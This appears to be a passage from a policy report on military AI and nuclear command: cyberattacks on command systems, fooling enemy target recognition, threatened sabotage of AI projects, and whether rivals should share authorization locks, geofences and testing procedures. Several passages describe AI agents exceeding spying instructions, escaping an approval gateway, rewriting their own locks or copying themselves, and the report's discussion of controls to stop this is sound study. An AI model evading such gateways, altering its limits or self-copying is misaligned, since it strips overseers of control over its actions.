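A false alarm can make a state think that its rival has broken into its command systems. As states learn that such attacks are possible, they have to wonder whether their own systems have been compromised, even when nobody has touched them.

The danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is more likely to break in undetected, and it has more hope of escaping retaliation altogether because its rival's arsenal is small. An ally that relies on B's protection may also take risks it would avoid if it knew B's weapons no longer worked.

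This argument assumes that rivals otherwise understand each other's nuclear forces fairly well. The superpowers broadly knew each other's missile numbers, though the Soviet Union hid Perimeter. North Korea and Pakistan are less well understood, because they reveal little about how they would use their weapons. In those cases, a secret cyberattack would add to existing misunderstanding, and it is hard to say how much difference it would make.

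### From an attack to a launch

Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear use or widen a nuclear war. In three of them, leaders lose control of their weapons. An intruder's software may trigger a launch by mistake, someone with false credentials may order one, or a missile may fly to the wrong target. The attacker might have intended only to keep the missiles from firing.

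In most of the other cases, leaders make a poor decision because they are confused or afraid. If their communications start failing, they may launch while they still can. They may also mistake spying on a command system for preparation to disable it, because the two use much the same methods. Stuxnet, for example, began by gathering information. An army's ordinary communications may share satellites or networks with its nuclear forces, so an attack meant to slow its tanks can look like the start of a nuclear strike.

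Most of these cases depend on several further assumptions. Leaders who discover that their forces are failing have a good reason to negotiate instead of starting a war they will probably lose. Lindsay also notes that command systems have produced hundreds, perhaps thousands, of false alarms but no launches. He considers all 21 cases very unlikely, but worth worrying about because a nuclear war would be so destructive.

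Attackers might still reply that disabling a rival's command saves lives if the rival was about to launch anyway. Let h be the chance that B launches in a crisis if A leaves its command system alone, r the extra chance that B tries to launch because of A's attack, and e the chance that the attack stops a launch. A's attack reduces the danger only if

(h + r) × (1 − e) < h

Suppose h is 1 percent and r is 5 percent, so that A's attack raises the chance that B tries to launch from 1 percent to 6 percent. If the attack would stop nine launches in ten, the danger falls from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. If it would stop only half, the danger rises to 3 percent. The attack has to stop at least five launches in six to avoid increasing the danger, and A cannot rehearse it on B's real system. Overconfidence in such an attack is one of Lindsay's 21 routes to war.

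Experience with other cyberattacks does not settle how large r is. Joshua Rovner argued in 2017 that states use cyber capabilities openly and see little blowback. Buchanan (2017) disputed that conclusion in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*. Even if Rovner was right about cyberattacks in general, few known ones have involved nuclear command, where a government has more to fear.

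Lindsay also thought very few states had the skill for such an operation. He wrote in 2019, before AI agents could break into networks largely on their own, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Agents may lower the skill needed to break in, but they also make it harder for the attacker to be sure that agents instructed only to spy will do nothing more.

### Deceiving an enemy's AI

An enemy can interfere with military AI itself as well as with communications, because target-recognition software can fail when it encounters something its training did not cover. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a robot that engineers had trained to detect people. All eight reached it undetected by moving or dressing in ways the engineers had not anticipated. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a program to protect AI from deception.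 Researchers have to devise attacks to test such defenses, so they also learn how to fool an enemy's systems.

If state A tricks state B's armed drone into overlooking a tank, it protects the tank's crew. But if A only confuses the drone, the drone may fire at a bus instead, likely one on A's side of the border. A therefore has reason to want B's drones to stop attacking whenever they become confused. B has reason to want them to continue, because drones that stop whenever A interferes with them give A an easy defense. Some drones in Ukraine carry on after losing their radio links, which shows how this contest can push armies toward weapons they cannot recall.

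If state A finds a flaw in state B's software, it also has to decide whether to tell B. A will keep quiet about a flaw that makes B's drones miss tanks, but would like B to fix one that makes them attack ambulances. The same flaw could do both, though, and reporting it would show B how closely A had studied its software.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed that states use the threat of sabotage to stop one another from building AI that greatly surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built such AI first might dominate the others, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals would so threaten to disrupt any project that came close, starting with covert cyberattacks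 and going as far as physical strikes on data centers. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The proposal addresses a danger similar to the one in this report's argument, but State A would protect itself from B's uncontrolled AI by stopping the project instead of making it safer. The two remedies can conflict, because a data center that A has helped B secure against thieves is also harder for A to sabotage.

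The proposal's defenders believe that rivals would consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so governments should make the threats predictable. It suggests agreeing on which responses are more serious, placing data centers away from cities and letting rivals see more of each other's projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence can work without a precise red line.

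In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether such an arrangement would be stable. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, it requires a state to strike before anyone has attacked it. The state must also judge from outside when a project is becoming dangerous. If it acts too early, it may start a needless war, and if it waits, the software may already exist in many copies. Developers who fear sabotage also have a reason to hide their work, which makes the judgment harder.

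A state cannot prove that it can disrupt a rival's training run with a cyberattack without helping the rival prevent the attack. Gartzke and Lindsay allow that a general reputation for skill, such as the United States gained from Stuxnet, may discourage some challenges. The ability to hit a data center with missiles is easier to believe, but using it against a nuclear-armed state could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. And a government whose training run failed for ordinary reasons during a crisis might blame its rival.

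Sabotage of this kind seems most defensible as a last resort against a project that is plainly out of control. Using it routinely to keep rivals from pulling ahead requires better information about their projects than governments have shown they possess.

### A more accurate weapon

Helping a rival make its weapons more reliable can also hurt the state that helps, even if nobody attacks the rival's systems, because more reliable weapons are usually better. Target recognition is a clear example.

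In this invented example, B's drones carry software that correctly classifies 90 percent of military vehicles and 90 percent of civilian ones, and A's help would raise both rates to 99 percent. The drones attack every vehicle the software classifies as military. In a peaceful year they examine 100 of A's vehicles near the border, none of which B's commanders want to hit. In a year of war they examine 10,000, of which 9,000 are military.

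| | At 90 percent | At 99 percent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful year: vehicles wrongly hit | 10 | 1 | 9 fewer |
| War: civilian vehicles wrongly hit | 100 | 10 | 90 fewer |
| War: military vehicles hit | 8,100 | 8,910 | 810 more |

A saves 9 vehicles in each year of peace. In a year of war, it saves 90 civilian vehicles but loses 810 more military ones, a net loss of 720. If every vehicle counts equally, A gains from helping only if war occurs in fewer than one year in 81.

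Counting vehicles equally leaves out the main danger of an accident, which is that it might start a war. If each wrongful strike in peacetime therefore counts ten times as much, A saves the equivalent of 90 vehicles in a peaceful year and benefits from helping as long as war comes less often than one year in nine. India and Pakistan have fought about five times since 1947, roughly once every 16 years, though mostly on a smaller scale than in this example. At that rate, whether A should help depends entirely on how much weight it gives to escalation.

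B could use the better software purely for restraint by ordering its drones to fire only when the software rates a target as almost certainly a tank. This would spare more civilian vehicles but also let more tanks escape. However, B can change that setting at any time, and A cannot make it permanent.

Suppose A instead helps B fit its drones with a coded lock that keeps them from firing near the border until a commander releases them. Suppose this also cuts wrongful strikes from ten to one in a peaceful year. In a war, B's commanders enter the code and the drones hit 8,100 military vehicles, the same number as without the lock. A therefore saves nine vehicles a year in peacetime and loses no more in war. The result is less favorable to A if the lock encourages B to field more drones, but the lock does not make the drones more accurate.

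### How often the rivals expect to fight

Some strategists would leave a rival's weapons unreliable. This makes sense if war is likely, or if the weapons tend to fail by not working, since a torpedo that usually sinks without exploding is mainly a problem for its owner. Leaving weapons unreliable makes less sense if they tend to fail by hitting the wrong target, particularly between states that seldom fight. The state facing those weapons then suffers from the errors every year but benefits from the missed shots only in a rare war.

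A government can instead limit its help to measures that restrain use, such as codes, geographic limits and timers that switch a weapon off. The case for such help requires the fewest assumptions about the future, because if a measure adds nothing to the rival's fighting power, A gains from it whether war comes every ten years or never. But it is hard to find such measures for AI and to limit the help to them. An engineer who explains how to test a timer may end up explaining how to test the software that finds targets.

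States could also exempt nuclear command from attack altogether. The case for this assumes that even if rivals fight, perhaps often, they can usually keep the war from becoming nuclear as long as both leaders can still control their forces. A government that thought nuclear war was coming anyway would want to keep its plans for disabling the enemy's command. Melanie Sisson's proposal is narrower, since it would still allow AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command but require that only humans start them.

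A formal ban on attacking command systems would be hard to enforce. Such attacks work only while they stay hidden, so inspectors could not easily look for them, and Lindsay observes that the parties would in effect be promising not to lie. A ban that covered satellites shared with the enemy's ordinary forces would also protect those forces. Gartzke and Lindsay expect that the United States would want to prepare such attacks in case deterrence failed, even if it benefited from a ban. They suggest that, at the very least, the president and the secretary of defense should understand and approve any such operation.

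They also recommend backup communications and a mix of different equipment, so that one flaw cannot disable a whole command system. A state could even welcome these improvements in its rival. The improvements would make the rival's retaliation more certain, but if the rival can already destroy several cities, the added danger in a war is small compared with the benefit of its leaders not fearing a loss of control. A government facing a rival as weakly armed as North Korea may still hope to stop every missile, so it will be much less willing to give up the means of trying.

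## Proposals to share safety methods for military AI

Since 2018, several American researchers and officials have applied the Cold War argument to military AI and considered helping China and Russia keep control of their systems. They agree that a rival's accidents can hurt the United States but differ on what it should share, from incident reports to features of the weapons.

### Danzig, CSET and the national commission

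In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, expected complex new technologies to bring accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage, and thought the American military would sometimes lose control of what it had created. He argued that staying ahead of rivals would not prevent this, because deterrence doesn't stop accidents. It might even increase the danger, since other countries soon acquire what the leader invents and would probably spend less on making it safe. He concluded that the United States had to "work with its opponents to facilitate their control" through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, joint emergency plans, norms and treaties.

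Danzig used "loss of control" for almost any failure, including sabotage, and he wrote about synthetic biology as well as AI. Imbrie and Kania narrowed the subject to AI in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They looked for measures that the United States could pursue with China and Russia to correct misperceptions, make policies and capabilities more transparent, and guard against inadvertent escalation. They justified these measures on grounds of both safety and security, since an AI system can fail on its own or because an enemy has corrupted its training data. They also recognized the main drawback of helping, which is that more reliable machine learning could let a competitor deploy military AI sooner and more effectively. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to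 Each Other About AI* suggested that discussions of testing could eventually extend to meetings between armed forces.

In 2020 Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, called for a "permissive action link for AI." The comparison emphasizes preventing unauthorized use, as these links do for nuclear weapons, but an AI equivalent would have to restrain the software as well as the soldiers. Matheny also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president, but his work there was on cooperation with friendly countries. He told the podcast Eye on AI (2020) that his group had proposed war games and an international working group on AI.

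NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's 2021 final report, recommended research on features that would keep sophisticated autonomous weapons from spreading, and suggested that the United States might share these features with Russia and China. Sharing them would help those states secure their weapons. One such feature might be encryption that stops a captor from copying a drone's software. The drone over Zaporizhzhia lacked this encryption.

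The commission's only proposal for Russia and China on safety and use control was to hold talks about AI's effect on crises and about reserving nuclear decisions for people. It wanted to work with American allies to develop standards for building and using AI weapons. Russia and China would have had no part in writing those standards, although the commission worried about them most and had found little evidence that their procedures were as rigorous as the American ones.

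### Proposals since 2025

In January 2025, RAND cited the nuclear locks as a precedent for sharing safety methods but thought it would be safer for the United States not to share any AI techniques with China. It preferred discussions of risk management, incident reporting and "red lines," the points at which a system's abilities or behavior become a serious concern. Its reasons mainly concerned safety, including the danger that an autonomous weapon's failure would set off a crisis.

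RAND was cautious because techniques that make AI safer can also make it more capable. Some do both directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to give answers that people rate highly, can teach it to respect freedom or to repeat party ideology. Developers can repurpose other techniques, for example by using a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack better. Scientists study the inner workings of AI models partly to find out whether they are safe, but a few of their discoveries have led, as a side effect, to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

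Like the critics of Soviet nuclear locks, RAND worried about risk compensation, in which better "seatbelts and brakes" let someone "drive faster and more dangerously." It also thought the United States could learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to do it. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 is close to what RAND recommended.

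In a study of AI and nuclear weapons, CNAS (2025) similarly favored risk reduction and crisis management with China and Russia. Jeffrey Ding was more interested in contacts between scientists. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that these contacts had to exist before a dangerous new capability made cooperation urgent. His example of a shared danger was an armed drone that enters contested waters by accident or because someone has hacked it.

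In November 2026, the American treasury secretary raised the idea of exchanging testing practices, which would go further into technical matters than RAND had advised. The same year, Sisson and Jiang proposed rules on cyberattacks based on use control and loss of control. These rules require each state to restrain its own forces without receiving any technology.

### Which research rivals could share

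*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, an Oxford-led paper by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), compares four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure is the computers and software that researchers share. Evaluations test what a system can do and how safely it behaves.

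For each area, they asked whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, improve the rival's position in particular, reveal other sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. Their answers were roughly these:

| Area | Advances AI generally | Favors the rival | Reveals secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly not | Avoidable in many cases | Can expose chips and data center security | Hidden flaws in the checking tools |
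| Protocols | Hardly | Hardly | Avoidable by choice of topic | Little, though states can bend standards to their interests |
| Infrastructure | Possibly, because it has many uses | Possibly, but hard to hide | Can expose existing national systems | Misuse and tampering |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Can teach ways to get more out of a model | Yes for cyberattack, no for many other topics | Joint tests can expose models to tampering |

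They judged verification and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. They did not rank the areas within each pair, advise against the harder ones or compare the benefits.

The ranking covers AI safety research in general and may not hold for weapons. NSCAI thought that states had no practical way to show one another whether a weapon was autonomous, because inspectors would need to see its code at short notice and few governments would allow that. Verification looks fairly easy in a data center, but it could therefore be the hardest of the four for weapons. Protocols seem to transfer better to military use. A common definition of an AI incident would fill a gap in the September 2026 agreement. Rivals could also agree on requirements for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Countries already agree on such requirements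 for encryption equipment while keeping their own designs secret.

The paper also shows that the contacts Ding wants exist in civilian research. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have worked with partners in China more often than with those in any other foreign country, though most American papers have no foreign coauthor. It is doubtful that such contacts would help weapons engineers, since Chinese and American nuclear specialists stayed in touch for years at civilian institutes without regaining access to the weapons complex.

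### An authorization lock

How much a state can safely share depends on the particular measure. The nearest equivalent to a PAL would be a lock that keeps an autonomous weapon from firing until a commander approves the mission. Engineers could build one with a digital signature, a mathematical stamp that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. It might work like this:

1. The commander's device signs a message that identifies the weapon, the mission and the time when the approval expires.
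2. A chip in the weapon, separate from the computer that runs the AI, checks the signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the chip closes the firing circuit. Otherwise the weapon can fly but cannot fire.
4. When the approval expires, the chip opens the circuit again.

The lock would stop a thief or an officer who lacked the key. The chip has to be separate because an AI system that could rewrite the lock could also open it.

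A state could share the idea of a cryptographic lock for weapons, and its rival's engineers could then build the lock into their own systems. The mathematics of digital signatures is public, and in a good design security depends on keeping only the key secret, as Bellovin argued for nuclear locks. Sharing the idea is more practical than shipping a chip, because the rival would probably distrust foreign hardware and American export controls cover some encryption software. Making the chip resist a skilled thief is harder, and by Ding's account of complex devices, helping a rival do so would require engineers who trust one another.

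The lock controls whether a weapon may attack, but not what it attacks. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, stressed in a response to NSCAI that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target. Approval given in the morning covers whatever targets the software selects in the afternoon. If the software has kept learning in between, its behavior may no longer be what the commander approved.

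As a partial solution, NSCAI proposed adding checkpoints during a mission, where a person must review the weapon's status before it continues. It wanted more checkpoints in a city than underwater or in space, where conditions change less and fewer people could be hit. It opposed requiring approval for every step, partly because commanders might then choose unguided weapons that do more harm to bystanders. Danzig, however, thought that keeping humans in the loop had little benefit and that this benefit was declining.

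If drones need an operator's approval for each attack, jamming can stop them from attacking. In an invented example, a unit's drones would make 1,000 attacks, 20 of them on the wrong target. Operators catch three-quarters of the errors in the attacks they review, but the radio works for only 60 percent of attacks. If drones without a link attack anyway, 11 attacks on the wrong target remain. If they hold their fire, only 3 remain, but the unit gives up 400 attacks. A rival would much prefer that drones without a link hold their fire, but their owner would have good military reasons to let them attack.

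A cyber agent has no firing circuit, so its owner could instead route its traffic through a gateway that connects to a foreign network only after someone approves. The gateway fails if the agent finds another way out, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

### A limit on area and time

Before launch, a commander can load a map boundary and an expiry time into a weapon. The weapon tracks its position with satellite navigation and motion sensors, and disarms itself if it leaves the area or runs out of time. In Ding's example, the drone would reach the contested waters unable to fire, though its arrival might still cause alarm. A small battery also limits how long the weapon can operate, and no programmer can override that limit.

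The boundary has to leave a margin for error. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the weapon must estimate its position from its own movements, and the estimate gets worse with time. The margin is at least

margin = position error + weapon range

If the error grows by 100 meters a minute (again an invented figure), it reaches 2 kilometers after 20 minutes. A drone that can hit targets 3 kilometers away should then disarm 5 kilometers before the border. An army that expects to be attacked at the border may refuse to leave that strip undefended.

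Such a limit would not have saved the six soldiers in the opening border example, because the drone never left its own side and the truck came to it. The drone needed a rule requiring its operator's approval before it fired near the border, which combines the boundary with an authorization lock.

The idea of barring armed drones from certain areas is easy to share, and any army with digital maps could apply it alone. Rivals might gain more by telling each other which areas are off limits to their drones. India and Pakistan, for instance, could exchange lists of these areas without any foreign technology. A drone that entered a listed area would then look more like a mistake. But each list would also show the other side where its troops were safe from drones, and the country that supplied the list could change its drones' settings within minutes in a crisis.

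A limit on where and how long a weapon can operate does not depend on recognizing targets, so it still holds if the targeting software learns something unexpected, provided that the AI cannot alter the map or the clock. The limit does not prevent harm within the permitted area and time, and an hour over a crowded street can be more dangerous than a week at sea. It is weakest for a cyber agent that can copy itself, since a timer on one computer does not stop a copy on another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share, for example, methods of preventing unapproved self-copying, if the methods reduce the overall risk and reveal nothing sensitive.

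### A testing procedure

A good test procedure can catch a fault before it is present in thousands of drones. The tester first writes down where the weapon will operate and which errors are unacceptable. The tester then assembles cases that might cause those errors, such as buses, decoys and tanks in fog, and runs the software on them before field trials. The army sets a pass mark in advance and tests again after every change. NSCAI notes that American policy already requires new tests when a revision changes how an autonomous weapon operates.

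Tests alone cannot prove that errors are extremely rare. If a weapon has probability p of an error on each trial, its chance of passing n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below p, testers need enough trials to push this chance down to 5 percent. For small p, that takes about

n = 3 / p

A weapon must pass 3,000 trials without an error to show that its error rate is below one in a thousand, and 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. The American standard for a warhead in an accident is one in a million. Warhead engineers avoid running that many trials by working out how a few simple parts behave in a fire or a crash. Nobody can yet do the same for software that has learned to recognize tanks.

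The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the battlefield and that the software stays the same. If the software changes every day, the army needs another 3,000 successful trials every day. The army could instead release new versions only after testing them, but its drones would then adapt more slowly to enemy tricks.

A state could share a document outlining such a procedure, along with general lessons, without revealing how a weapon finds its targets. One such lesson is Ding's advice that soldiers should try early prototypes, before a design becomes hard to change. He told Wang that correct code can still contribute to accidents if the menus are confusing or an oversensitive touch screen registers unintended commands.

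The test cases are much harder to share. They would show a rival what an army's sensors detect and what fools its software, and would help the rival build drones that hit more tanks. Choosing good cases also depends partly on tacit knowledge, so the two countries' engineers would have to work together. The treasury secretary's proposed exchange could be fairly safe or quite risky, depending on whether the countries share the outline or the tests.

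### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A permissive action link (PAL), the lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, stays with a single warhead that is kept under guard. But a thief can copy a drone's targeting program without copying a lock built into the drone's hardware. If the lock is only a few lines of code, anyone who can edit the program can delete it, and an owner that finds it inconvenient can remove it from a whole fleet with one update.

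Armies also use this software every day. A nuclear commander may never notice a lock that fails to open once in a thousand tries, but an army that launches 5,000 drones a day will lose the use of five of them daily, and its soldiers will soon look for a way around the lock. Hundreds of junior officers would also need the codes, and use control is harder when more people hold them.

A lock on a stored warhead does not affect any battle, but military AI is used daily, so a state that improved the reliability of Russian drone software in 2026 would have affected the war in Ukraine within weeks. The software is also updated often, which makes the help go out of date quickly, so the helper must either keep helping or teach the rival a procedure it can repeat by itself.

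Nuclear engineers worked toward agreed standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the levels of risk that societies now accept in defense systems to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems, and finds that governments have not yet agreed on acceptable levels for AI. Two rivals could therefore adopt the same test for an armed drone and still disagree about how many errors the drone may make.

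The Cold War comparison is more useful for politics than for engineering. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* uses it to argue that rivalry in AI need not rule out cooperation, but a government cannot learn from it which methods are safe to share. Aviation, which Danzig also considered, is in some ways a closer parallel. Airlines fly many copies of the same aircraft every day, and what investigators learn from one crash can prevent others.

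### Whether rivals need help

Sceptics doubt that a rival needs help making its military AI controllable. A government already wants to control its weapons, since a drone that picks the wrong target may kill its own side's soldiers. China's Communist Party has insisted on control of the army throughout its rule. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers would probably discover most American techniques eventually, though it thinks that even a few months' lead could matter. If the sceptics are right, the United States would be giving away secrets to rivals that already want to develop such methods.

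However, competition can weaken a government's reasons for caution. Imbrie and Kania feared that military powers would rush unsafe or untested systems into service to gain an advantage. NSCAI expected the same pressure to favor weapons that react faster and leave people less time to intervene. It noted that Russia had sent poorly performing robot vehicles with some autonomy to fight in Syria. This evidence is thin, and an American commission is not a neutral judge of how careful the United States and Russia are. The United States is under the same pressure, so China has a similar interest in American testing. Imbrie and Kania did not try to measure how much each country cares about safety, and they acknowledged that bureaucracy may slow armies down anyway.

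Even if the pressure is real, it does not justify every kind of help. In another invented example, six months of extra testing would cut the chance of a serious accident in state B's forces from 10 percent to 4 percent. The accident would do 100 units of harm to B and 200 to state A, and B expects the delay to do it 8 units of harm in lost military advantage. Testing would reduce B's expected harm from an accident by only 0.06 × 100, or 6 units, so B skips it, although it would reduce the two states' combined expected harm from an accident by 18. B already understands the danger, so a warning from A about accidents would not change its decision.

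A could show B how to test more quickly. If that reduced the disadvantage of delay from 8 to 5, a B in a hurry would find testing worthwhile, and A would be safer. But a cautious B that would have tested anyway would use the faster method to put its weapons into service sooner, which may make A less safe.

A could also offer to run the same tests on its own weapons, so that neither state would gain by skipping them. B would then want to check that A had run the tests, and A would have to decide how much of its weapons' code to show B's inspectors.
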